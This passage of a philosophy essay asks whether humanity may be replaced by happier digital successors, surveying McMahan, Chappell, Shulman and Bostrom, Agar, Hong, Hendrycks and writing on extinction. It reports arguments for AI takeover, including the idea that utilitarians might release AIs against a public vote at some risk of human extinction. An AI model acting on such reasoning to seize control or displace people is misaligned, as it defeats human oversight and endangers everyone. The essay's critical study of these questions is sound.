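Singer has since become a hedonistic utilitarian. McMahan thinks this makes no difference to whether persons are replaceable. That depends on whether a utilitarian's reasons are impersonal or concern only those who will exist anyway, and this question arises for both pleasure and desires.

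### Saving a life or starting one

Singer also relied on the non-identity problem. If Clare does wrong by having the child with the shorter life, we must sometimes care about the lives of people who may never exist, and he took this as a step towards accepting replacement. McMahan replies that Clare will have one child either way, while replacement adds a person who would otherwise not have existed.

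He grants, for the sake of argument, that our reason to create someone who will live to 80 instead of a different person who will live to 60 may be as strong as our reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Each would provide an extra twenty years. But suppose we must choose between saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, and creating someone who will live to 60. Either choice would provide sixty good years, yet it is hard to believe that we have just as much reason to create the new person. McMahan notes that Parfit never said we do.

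This directly challenges the total view, which ranks the two choices equally, just as it ranks life extension and replacement equally in Arrhenius's pure case. Grief might explain part of our reaction, but most people would probably still save the 20-year-old if nobody would miss her.

### What makes a future yours

McMahan's own explanation begins with what makes it rational to care about your future. In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan discusses Parfit's case in which a surgeon divides a dying man's brain and puts one half into each of his two brothers' bodies. Either half alone would have been enough for the man to survive. But he can't be both of the resulting people, so Parfit concludes that he ceases to exist, although most of what matters to him in survival continues.

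On this view, psychological relations are what matter. In ten years, for example, you may remember today's events, carry out a plan you are making now, or still have the same beliefs and character. McMahan adds continuity of consciousness, which can hold without these connections. Suppose someone is about to erase all your memories, desires and character traits while keeping your brain conscious, and then torture whoever is left. Williams thought it would still make sense to fear the torture.

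The strength of your present interest in a future benefit therefore depends on how good the benefit will be and how closely you are connected to the later self who receives it. Suppose we multiply the two, using invented numbers. A late fetus with 80 good years ahead and a connection of 0.01 to its later self has an interest worth 0.8 years. A 20-year-old with 60 good years ahead and an average connection of 0.5 has an interest worth 30 years. This explains why a young adult's death seems much worse than a fetus's, even though the fetus loses more years.

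McMahan believes there is a reason to create a person who will have a good life, but that it is weaker than the reason to provide the same benefit by satisfying someone's existing interest. He therefore accepts a limited form of replaceability. If a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the resulting person's life short and poor, there can be a reason to end the pregnancy and conceive a healthier child. He accepts that consistency requires the same judgment about some premature infants. Persons normally have far stronger interests than fetuses or infants do, so the prospect of creating a somewhat happier person almost never outweighs the reason not to kill an existing one.

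The psychological connections must also run through the same working brain tissue. Parfit thought that a perfect replica would be as good for him as his own survival, but McMahan thinks he would have no self-interested reason to care about his replica's future. If McMahan is right, a technician who destroyed Ana's brain while scanning it would frustrate her interest in living, even if the upload woke up remembering her childhood. Replacing everyone with digital copies of themselves would then do almost nothing to satisfy the interests of the people who died.

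### Large numbers and the constraint on killing

Suppose the reason to satisfy an existing person's interest is a thousand times as strong as the reason to create someone who will enjoy the same benefit. It would take more than a thousand newcomers to outweigh one islander's interest in living, and more than eight trillion to outweigh the interests of everyone now alive. As with comparativism, a higher ratio would only raise the number of newcomers required. McMahan calls this the problem of numbers and gives it as one reason he can't accept any form of utilitarianism.

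He therefore adds deontological constraints against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. These constraints don't depend on how much the victim loses. Suppose a man has one day to live and will spend it in bed. He has only a weak interest in surviving until tomorrow, but killing him still seems seriously wrong because it fails to respect him as an autonomous person. In *Death, Killing, and War*, McMahan likewise argues that the badness of death for the victim cannot adequately explain why killing is wrong.

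McMahan thinks the constraints are stronger when the victim has a higher moral status, which leaves open whether some successors could have stronger protection than we do. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, he notes that most people already reason this way when they say that killing an animal is less serious than killing a person.

He doesn't think any constraint is absolute. Killing and replacing a person may be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, but he suggests that it may be enough if this is never permissible in practice. He gives no threshold. If we again suppose that it takes a million rescued lives to justify killing one person, and that creating a life counts for a thousandth as much as saving one, it would take a billion new lives to justify each killing, or 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> to justify killing everyone now alive. Trillions of successors would be far too few, but the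 10<sup>30</sup> future lives implied by Bostrom's cautious estimate are more than a hundred billion times the number required.

McMahan's best defence is that only the lives that depend on the killing count towards the threshold. If successors could settle other stars while people stayed on Earth, killing everyone would make room for very few of those 10<sup>30</sup> lives. He could also refuse to count new lives towards the threshold at all, which would rule out killing anyone merely to create successors. But suppose killing one innocent person were the only way to stop a gas that would painlessly make everybody infertile. In deciding whether to kill, we would have to ignore all the generations that would never exist and consider only how much childlessness would upset people now alive.

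### Chappell's two kinds of reason

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell also gives weight to newcomers while favouring people who already exist. In his terms, saving someone's life serves both a *person-directed* reason, which concerns her in particular, and an *impersonal* reason to want good lives in the world. Creating someone serves only the impersonal reason.

In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) defends the impersonal reason with a thought experiment. Unless you pick and eat a particular apple, a colony of flourishing people will appear in a distant place that nobody else can reach. Eating the apple seems wrong, although nobody in the colony exists yet. Having a child is different because pregnancy and parenthood demand so much of people. Chappell thinks this explains why nobody has to have children, so we needn't conclude that happy lives have no value.

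Existing people still seem to come first. Suppose you can either greatly improve the life of Ann, who is barely getting by, or create a new person, Ben, who will be as well off as Ann would become. It seems clear that you should help Ann. Chappell thinks this may be mostly because she is badly off, since he is less sure what to do if she is already thriving. If we should favour her even then, he suggests giving extra weight to the interests of anyone who exists, or will exist, whatever we choose. We may then give less weight to a possible person's happiness, but not to their misery. If we discounted their misery and created them, they would then exist and deserve full weight, and we would predictably regret our choice.

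Chappell tentatively guesses that creating a good life counts for about half as much as saving one, but he is very unsure and could accept anything from a fifth to four-fifths. At one half, if someone replaced the ten islanders with ten newcomers who would have 41 units each, the newcomers' lives would count for 205 and the islanders' loss for 400. But twenty such newcomers would count for 410, enough to outweigh the islanders' loss. The same weighting implies that the killing in Knutsson's Suboptimal Paradise is wrong, because it raises total welfare only slightly.

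In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell adds that death is bad partly because it thwarts people's plans, and this harm could outweigh the gain from replacing someone with a slightly happier person. He also explains a sense in which people are irreplaceable even if a utilitarian may trade one life for another. In one example, Connie has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims, and is as indifferent between them as she would be between a $20 bill and two tens. She makes a moral mistake even if she is right that the total value is the same either way. Each victim matters separately, so she should feel torn. Someone who thinks this way can regret the islanders' deaths however happy the newcomers are, but may still decide that the newcomers' happiness outweighs the loss.

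Like the narrow view, this extra weight does not specially protect existing people against successors who will exist anyway. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) distinguishes *existential benefits*, which people get by being brought into existence, from ordinary benefits to people who exist or will exist regardless. A successor's happiness is an existential benefit of the decision to build it, but anything we do for it after that is an ordinary benefit.

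### Ten trillion successors

Suppose that killing all eight billion people now alive would make room for ten trillion successors, or 1,250 for each victim, and that each successor would gain as much welfare as each victim lost. On Chappell's tentative figure of one half, his two kinds of reason favour the killing by 625 to 1. Even on the thousand-to-one ratio in McMahan's case, the successors narrowly outweigh everyone's interest in living. McMahan can still condemn the killing, because 1,250 new lives for each victim is far below a threshold of a billion. Someone who accepts Chappell's two kinds of reason could add the same constraint, but the reasons themselves, like comparativism, don't distinguish killing from letting die.

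Letting people die is harder for McMahan to rule out. Suppose a plague will painlessly kill everyone, and a company can use its only factory either to make a cure or to launch a ship that will found the successors' colony. Launching the ship doesn't kill anybody, so the constraint on killing doesn't apply. On the ratios used here, both accounts favour the ship.

Chappell's point about demanding sacrifices may help some of the victims. If people don't have to give up everything for the global poor, they presumably don't have to give up their lives for strangers who don't yet exist, so anyone who owned a dose of the cure could take it. But the company's directors couldn't use this excuse to save everybody else, because most of the lives at stake would be other people's. They would need a further duty that doesn't rest only on adding up benefits, perhaps a duty to rescue people in danger.

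Withholding life extension is also a way of letting people die, but on McMahan's account we have weaker interests in the distant future, because our connections to our future selves normally weaken with time. Suppose an eighty-year-old's connection to her later self halves every fifty years. Her present interest in a treatment that gave her a thousand more good years would then equal an interest in only about 72 undiscounted years. Bostrom's gamble on superintelligence risks killing everyone for a chance at 1,400 years of life. If they would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, the same assumption lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 57%.

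If the reason to create a new person is impersonal, her thousand years would not shrink in this way. If existing interests had a priority of only ten to one, creating the new person would count for 1,000 and extending the old woman's life for 720. Chappell's account avoids this result because the impersonal reason also applies to all the old woman's extra years, and the person-directed reason adds to it. McMahan could say the same about the old woman's distant years.

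How the treatment works may also matter. If one injection at 80 gives her all thousand years, withholding it frustrates an interest that is mostly about a distant and rather different person. If she needs a new dose every ten years, each time she will want the next decade about as much as most people want theirs. Refusing her a dose at 300 could frustrate as strong an interest as refusing her one at 80.

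## Could posthumans have stronger claims than people now alive?

The extra weight that McMahan and Chappell give to existing people doesn't favor us over posthumans who already exist. Those posthumans might even have stronger claims than we do. They might gain more from each resource, as a hungry person gains more from a meal than someone who has just eaten. Or they might have a higher moral status, so that the same harm would matter more if it happened to them.

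### Utility monsters and digital minds

Nozick described the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Suppose a loaf of bread adds at most 10 units of welfare to anyone's life, even when it saves them from starving, but always adds 1,000 to the monster's. Total utilitarianism then implies that the monster should get every loaf. Nozick thought it unacceptable that we should all "be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but he pointed out that a huge population, which is easy to imagine, would raise the same problem for utilitarians.

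In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that computer programs could be utility monsters, if programs can have welfare at all. They consider that name insulting and use *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They list nine ways digital minds might qualify.

Digital minds might have stronger claims than people now alive partly because they could get more life from the same time and resources. Once engineers have built one digital mind, they can copy it as fast as they can supply the hardware, so its population could grow as much in part of a human lifetime as ours would in several centuries. Each copy might also need less energy than a person. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Digital minds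 could probably also think thousands of times faster than we do. A mind running a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is what counts.

Digital minds might also enjoy life more. An animal that stays in a fire for a few seconds can lose every chance of having offspring, but no single meal or sexual encounter brings a comparable gain. Natural selection would therefore have favored making our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and making pleasures fade through boredom. Engineers could build minds without these limits. If welfare consists in getting what you want, they could also build minds whose desires are easy to satisfy, such as a desire that a certain red button be pressed at least once. Some philosophers refuse to count silly desires, but virtual reality could satisfy more respectable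 ones, such as desires for friendship and knowledge, with few resources.

Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a strange coincidence if human brains were the best size for producing welfare. Much of the cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people are as aware as anyone else and have the same moral status.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that cheap copying could make digital minds very numerous but doesn't make any single one a super-beneficiary. The post also suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist could still call that an excellent life, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods would not. These objections don't affect the argument from running costs, which alone could give digital minds a strong claim when resources are scarce.

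Super-beneficiaries may take a while to appear. Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created. Many respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds so quickly. Another reason for doubt was that companies would have little commercial incentive to build them, since software can do jobs such as accounting without feeling intense pleasure.

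### Why other moral views are affected too

Someone who rejects utilitarianism can say that nobody has to give everything they own to whoever would enjoy it most. On a narrow person-affecting view, we also should not create super-beneficiaries if they would harm existing people. But once they exist, even their potential gains from faster hardware count, since those gains would go to minds that are already running.

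Ordinary principles of fairness could then cause problems for humans. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government pays everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds qualify and keep multiplying, each share will eventually be too small to keep a human alive. If the government instead spends the money where it does the most good, it may have to choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. If each digital mind also had one vote, digital minds would control taxes and property law once they outnumbered humans.

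*Questions about and Objections* replies that governments already pay disability benefits, and few people consider this unfair to those who don't receive them. Humans could similarly get a larger income because they cost more to keep alive. This is a good answer while there is enough money for everyone, but it gives a government no guidance when the money needed to keep one person alive would keep a hundred digital minds running.

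Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting the problem in advance with rules on reproduction and voting. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would regulate the machines, perhaps by requiring parents to pay a deposit towards each child's needs. If people could copy themselves before an election, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Because such rules could apply to humans too, applying them to digital minds would not be mere prejudice. But copies who had lived separate lives for decades could reasonably object to sharing a vote, and limits on reproduction do not address the claims of minds that already exist.

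We might claim a right to favour our own kind, as states favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression and cruelty to animals. They add that favouring members of our own communities might not mean favouring humans, because an AI that has worked beside you for years may be a closer associate than a stranger on the other side of the world.

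### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all the resources that an advanced civilisation might control:

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | For a total utilitarian | From an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far worse than B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Far worse than A |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps over 90% as good as A |

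Each side gives up little under Policy C, and it appeals to anyone who is unsure which side is right or wants to avoid a fight. The 99.99% is simple arithmetic, but as *Questions about and Objections* notes, Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they got from enormous wealth to 90%. Presumably they think extra resources do less and less for people who are already rich.

We can test this by assuming that every tenfold increase in resources improves human lives by one step, starting from zero at today's level. If total resources grew a millionfold, humans would be six steps up under A. Under C they would have a hundred times today's resources, so they would be two steps up, a third as good. But Bostrom's supercluster has 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and a star like the Sun gives off roughly 10<sup>13</sup> times as much energy as humanity uses. With all that energy, humans would be 26 steps up under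 A and 22 under C, which is about 85% as good. So the 90% figure is roughly plausible for a civilisation that spans galaxies, but much too high for one that never leaves the Earth.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) objects that under this compromise the AIs get the cosmos while humans "get to live in a terrarium", though on the galactic scale the human share would include a billion stars. The essay makes a better point about cases where no compromise is available. If the public voted to keep humans in charge forever, it argues, some utilitarians might release AIs to stop this, even at some risk of human extinction. A committed total utilitarian would choose B over A, and Shulman and Bostrom agree that the theory implies this. They recommend C partly because they don't think anyone should be so sure of the theory.

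Shulman and Bostrom consider it harder to make the arrangement last, because once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would want them to have humanity's 0.01% too. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humanity's share. Designing a mind's wishes for our own benefit may seem sinister, like engineering an obedient child. They reply that parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, while programmers have to give a digital mind some wishes or other. Minds with 99.99% of everything would also have little reason to feel exploited.

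### Can anyone rank above a person?

Super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than ours even if everyone had the same moral status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) describes a model, tentatively defended by David DeGrazia, on which all sentient beings have equal status but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. On this model, we should normally save a human before a dog because the human has more to lose. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks status matters separately, so we should give a higher-status being's suffering more weight even if the suffering is no worse.

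Allen Buchanan doubts that anyone could have a higher moral status than persons do. In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he treats a person as someone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them. He thinks this ability works as a threshold, so everyone who has it has the same status, however well they reason. If technology made someone a far better reasoner, they would be an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being. Buchanan admits that we may just be failing to imagine a higher threshold, but he won't believe in one until someone describes it.

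Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, reports McMahan's reply that another being could have stronger protection against being sacrificed than we do. It is hard to see how this could be so if nobody may ever sacrifice a person, but most of us think it would be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant if this were the only way to save a town. If saving a million people would justify killing one person, for example, it might take a billion to justify killing one posthuman.

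Agar also thinks there could be a further threshold above ours. A language school may put students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but any of them who improved enough would move up to the advanced class. The differences between human reasoners might be like those within the intermediate class. Agar calls beings above this further threshold *post-persons*. He says we can't describe what would qualify them, because anyone who fully understood their kind of reasoning could do some of it and would already be a post-person.

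Many philosophers already recognise three levels of moral status. Rocks have none, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. He infers from this that a higher level probably exists, because human abilities cover only a small part of the possible range and it would be surprising if no level lay above ours. He adds that we should defer to sincere, cognitively superior beings on the question, as a mathematician of modest ability defers to a great one.

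Three cases, one of them a rock, are a weak basis for generalising. Deferring to experts is also risky when they stand to gain from their own verdict. Agar requires post-persons to be sincere, but many aristocrats sincerely believed they were better than their servants. Better reasoners might also conclude that ranking beings by how well they reason is a mistake.

Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, challenges the idea that enhancement would strengthen a being's moral claims. He expects radically enhanced beings to control their mental states directly, and argues that much of our sense of vulnerability comes from lacking such control. Someone who can switch off grief or pain may need less protection from other people. By contrast, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases status on respect for persons, as Buchanan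 does, is committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher status than the rest of us.

### Sacrificing humans for post-persons

Agar believes post-persons are possible but thinks it would be wrong to create them. He assumes that they would always treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, but fears that it would then be morally permissible for them to do terrible things to us.

Post-persons might start by sacrificing us rather than one another in emergencies. Agar is more worried about what he calls *supreme opportunities*, when sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We don't allow lethal experiments on human beings, however useful the results would be, but we do allow them on monkeys. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us, and if they had descended from us, we would be good models for their diseases. We should not expect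 much in return, since no hospital would treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease while human patients were waiting. Our complaint would be against whoever created the post-persons, since the post-persons themselves would be acting rightly.

This argument depends on why nobody may sacrifice a person just to benefit others. If persons are protected because they can reason about what to do, post-persons would have to respect us too. If they are protected because no one ranks above them, we would lose that protection when post-persons arrived. Agar prefers the second explanation because we think it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to experiment on monkeys for human benefit. But neither carrots nor monkeys can reason in the required way, so both explanations fit these examples equally well.

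Even if post-persons could not kill us, they might exclude us from politics. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* observes that our political institutions are too complicated for some adults with cognitive disabilities, and that we don't let children vote. Beings who could cooperate in much more sophisticated ways might claim a similar right to build institutions we could not understand.

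Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us justly, yet his evidence comes from a world where people often mistreat animals. Douglas argues that the relevant comparison is a world where people always treat animals as morality requires. If that included compensating animals for any harm, they might be no worse off than in a world without people. Similarly, we might be no worse off for living with post-persons.

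Douglas also argues that the harm to us could be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with all our animals but no people. Creating people would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich lives. It isn't clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. By the same reasoning, it might be permissible to create post-persons even if ordinary people suffered for it.

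The comparison is uncomfortable, though we are poorly placed to judge it fairly because we are the ones who benefited. The observer also loses nothing, whereas people deciding whether to create post-persons would be deciding whether to expose themselves and their children to sacrifice. Even someone who thinks the resulting world would be better may deny that people have to accept that risk. Douglas notes that we could instead raise the status of people who already exist. This would benefit them if they survived the change, but anyone who declined would still be at risk.

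None of this would justify killing people to create post-persons. A being that doesn't exist yet has no moral status to respect, so the higher status it would have cannot give it a right to exist. Its future welfare may still give us an impersonal reason to create it.

### Hong's priority for groups

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) argues that replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries would be worse even if only welfare matters. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten "supers", each with 100 times as much welfare. Swapping one human for ten supers always improves the world under the total view, and also under views that rank outcomes by average welfare or give priority to worse-off individuals. Repeating the swap enough times would leave no humans.

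Hong proposes giving priority to worse-off *groups* instead. Many people would rather save the last polar bears than build a mall that would add more welfare in total, and he thinks this may be because the bears are badly off as a group. The value of an outcome is

g(W<sub>s</sub>) + g(W<sub>h</sub>)

where W<sub>s</sub> is the total welfare of the supers, W<sub>h</sub> is the total welfare of humans, and *g* is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Once the supers have a great deal of welfare, a little more for humans can add more value than a lot more for them.

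If humans get *x*% of all resources, and supers get a thousand times as much welfare from each unit, the value is

√(1000 × (100 − x)) + √x

This is highest when *x* is about 0.1, so humans should get 0.1% of everything. If supers were ten thousand times as efficient as humans, the best human share would be 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If *g* is a logarithm, the best division is roughly equal.

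With the square root, however, replacement is only slightly worse than the best division. Giving everything to the supers has a value of 316.2, while the best division has a value of 316.4, which is only 0.05% higher. If keeping humans alive brought even a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the whole future, replacing them would have the higher expected value. A logarithm makes replacement much worse, but the best division then gives humans half the universe, however little they gain from it.

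The theory also needs a rule about creating groups. If a society with 1,000 units of welfare split into two groups with 500 each, its value would rise from √1000 (about 32) to √500 + √500 (about 45). Hong imagines creating such a division by slightly oppressing bald people, which wouldn't improve anything. He therefore says that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable, so we have no reason to create supers. But this also means that creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse, which he admits is an unsavoury result.

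Hong leaves open which groups count. If each individual were a separate group, his theory would become ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and supers formed one group, it would give humans no special protection. He answers that we should identify the relevant groups partly by asking which distributions seem better, as we already do when we think about historical injustice.

Hong's theory has a more serious defect for anyone who wants to protect existing people. It protects humanity as a group but none of its members. Killing the ten islanders and replacing them with ten happier human beings would be an improvement under his formula. A government could even satisfy it by letting everyone now alive die and then breeding a small, contented human population.

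### Eigenism and the happy stranger

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes in *Eigenism* that whoever judges an outcome should weight each being's welfare by how much of the judge's identity that being carries. The outcome's value is the sum of *c* × *w* over all beings, where *w* is a being's welfare and *c* is that weight. A society's identity includes its laws, shared memories and relationships. When several beings carry the same piece of an identity, they divide the credit for it.

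Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than ours. A utilitarian might have to approve of the sale, but Hendrycks thinks the mayor would betray the city by making it, because the machine has no part in the city's life.

He also uses the formula to oppose replacing humanity with trillions of barely happy AIs. Suppose existing people have a welfare of 50 each and together carry all of their society's identity. A fifth of that identity, such as common knowledge and a shared language, is generic, and newcomers would have it too. If an enormous number of newcomers arrive with a welfare of 1 each, they take almost all the credit for the generic fifth. The society's score falls from 50 to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1, or 40.2, and further newcomers make almost no difference.

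*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that similarity to us doesn't make anyone's suffering matter more. If two alien species could suffer equally, it would be absurd to care more about the one whose brains were more like ours. Dividing credit among copies is even harder to accept, since torturing a million copies of someone already being tortured would then make things no worse. In Hendrycks's table of estimates, a person's own welfare counts for about 900 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's. A comment in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* notes that the family dog gets about 75% as much weight as all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, but even accurate estimates would leave the weighting by similarity unjustified.

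The formula also fails to rule out replacement by beings who are *very* happy. If the newcomers had a welfare of 1,000 each, the society's score would rise to about 240. If they then killed everyone else, their welfare would still have the generic weight of one fifth, so the score would be 0.2 × 1,000, or 200, which is four times the score before they came. Living together would score higher, unless our resources could raise the newcomers' welfare above 1,200. Hendrycks avoids this result in the Chicago example only by assuming that the machine has no connection to the city, and an AI that had learned from human writing would have some connection.

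Posthumans could also use Eigenism against us. A posthuman mayor would have the same reason to protect a posthuman city, even if that meant taking the last human park. Hendrycks hopes to prevent this by giving AIs long, private histories with particular people, so that an AI that lost those people would lose part of itself. People with such a companion might be fairly safe, but someone no AI had known would matter to the posthuman mayor about as little as a foreign stranger does in Hendrycks's table.

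## Would it be wrong to let humanity die out if nobody were killed?

Most people who welcome successors hope that artificial minds will take over gradually and peacefully, while humans have fewer children or none. Suppose this happens over several centuries, with everyone free to have a family, as Shiller recommends. Everybody lives a full life, and the last human dies of old age, cared for by machines. McMahan's constraint on killing doesn't apply here, so any objection to this future must rest on something else.

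### Three views of extinction

Torres sorts views about extinction by how they judge Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. A machine killing eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill so many, but nothing bad would have happened if humanity died out because people freely chose not to have children. Torres mostly accepts this view.

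On *further-loss views*, the later absence of human beings can also be bad, however it came about. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. Other further-loss theorists would regret the loss of art, unfinished science or the memory of the dead.

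*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity died out, either because life contains too much suffering or because we do so much damage to other species. Most of them would welcome a peaceful decline but oppose killing people to bring extinction about. The philosopher David Benatar would accept extinction only if it came about through people not having children, and the motto of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is "May we live long and die out".

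Torres applies these views mainly to a superintelligence that has no moral value itself. Successors with good lives would not change an equivalence theorist's judgment, which depends only on what happens to human beings as humanity dies out. They could matter a great deal to a further-loss theorist, because happy successors could make up for lost welfare and competent ones could complete our work in physics. Someone who values humanity for its own sake would still regret its absence.

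Pro-extinctionists would disagree with one another about successors. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. The same reasoning applies to any machine that can suffer, so he should oppose creating such successors even if he welcomed our disappearance. Those who favor extinction for environmental reasons would care mostly about how the successors affected the environment.

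### How much would surviving successors save?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has applied this kind of reasoning to the violent case. He says it would be a devastating tragedy if every human died, and he doesn't want anyone to be forcibly replaced. But he denies that it would be bad on the scale of Bostrom's estimates, because an AI civilisation could still spread across the galaxies, which would avoid much of the loss beyond the eight billion deaths.

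How much we should sacrifice to make extinction less likely depends partly on whether extinction would destroy all future value. If it would, almost any sacrifice might be worth making to lower the risk slightly. Barnett thinks that if successors would carry on, it could be better to develop AI faster and save more people through medicine, even at a slightly higher risk to the species. He thinks people who would accept billions of early deaths in order to pause AI development care more about potential future humans than about actual ones.

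Barnett is right that, on the total view, an AI takeover need not destroy all future value. But suppose a future led by humans would contain 10<sup>30</sup> good lives, and the successors' future would be worth 1% less. The shortfall would equal 10<sup>28</sup> good lives, more than a billion billion times the number of people now alive. So Barnett needs the two futures to be about equally good in expectation, not just for successors to preserve most of the value. He could argue that nobody knows which future would be better, but that claim is hard to assess while experts disagree about whether artificial minds would be conscious or happy.

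We would have much less to regret if humanity died out peacefully, because nobody would die early and, if our successors did at least as well as we would have done, no welfare would be lost. People who still object must think that something other than early deaths and lost welfare matters.

### Who could reasonably object?

Finneron-Burns argues on contractualist grounds that permitting extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on existing people. On her account, someone can reasonably reject a principle only because of what it would mean for them, so only harms to existing people count. People who never exist have no complaint, and nobody can complain on their own behalf that the universe would be poorer.

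This condition also rules out some ways of ending humanity without killing anyone. For example, a gas that painlessly made everyone infertile would take away a choice that matters greatly to many people, so they could reasonably reject any principle that allowed someone to release it.

Voluntary childlessness is less straightforward, because it can affect people who didn't choose it. Suppose Rosa has spent her life restoring a forest that will need human care for another two hundred years. If her neighbours decide not to have children, they may ruin her project and make her miserable. But a principle that guaranteed a next generation might force unwilling women to bear children, and their objection would be far stronger than Rosa's. She can't reasonably blame her neighbours, though she might blame a government that had made it impossible to afford a family.

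Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because ending humanity would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that existence is an important benefit to the people who receive it.

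Kaczmarek and Beard answer her in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, where they restate their principle that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty, reasonably expecting it to help others achieve a greater good, we wrong that person by failing to promote that good. The principle is most convincing when the good is unfinished, as when a scientist ruins her health starting a project that nobody bothers to complete. It is less convincing when a soldier dies to free her town and the townspeople live out their lives in freedom, because she seems to have achieved what she died for even if their grandchildren have no children. And if our forebears mainly wanted a flourishing civilisation, humanity's successors might provide one.

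### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. Handfield, in *A good exit*, explains the argument through Lenman's comparison with infertility. A couple who planned to have children and find they can't may lose one of their dearest hopes. A generation that learns it will be the last suffers a similar loss, because many of its projects need later people to carry them on. But the stars will eventually go out, so some generation has to suffer this loss, and postponing the end only changes which generation it is.

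Lenman still thinks it is reasonable to want humanity to continue after us. We want successors who will remember us and value our work, much as people want children. This concern comes from our own place in history, and it can be outweighed if the people who came next would suffer badly.

The inevitability of extinction doesn't by itself show that its date is unimportant, since it is usually worse to die at thirty than at eighty. But someone who dies at thirty loses fifty years, and Lenman's argument requires that nobody suffers a comparable loss when there are fewer generations. The narrow person-affecting view supports him, since the missing generations never exist, but the total view does not. Suppose each generation has 500 units of welfare, except the last, which has 100 fewer because its projects come to nothing. Ten generations then have 4,900 units in total, and a thousand have 499,900.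 The last generation loses 100 units either way, but the longer history contains 990 more generations of good lives.

Handfield points out that people's own losses also favour carrying on, since those who would otherwise be the last generation always have a reason to want another. The new last generation can't complain that this made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. If each generation acted on this reason, humanity would continue for as long as it could, although no date for its end would be better than another from Lenman's impersonal standpoint. Handfield thinks this could eventually lead to a tragic conflict, in which people badly want descendants whose lives would be so wretched that it would be impartially better not to create them.

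The reason to carry on also gets weaker the further away the ending is. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. Similarly, an ending five centuries away would do little harm to the projects of people now alive. It would matter far more to the people born near the end, unless the successors continued their projects.

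### What do other people think?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five conditions. In the control condition, participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

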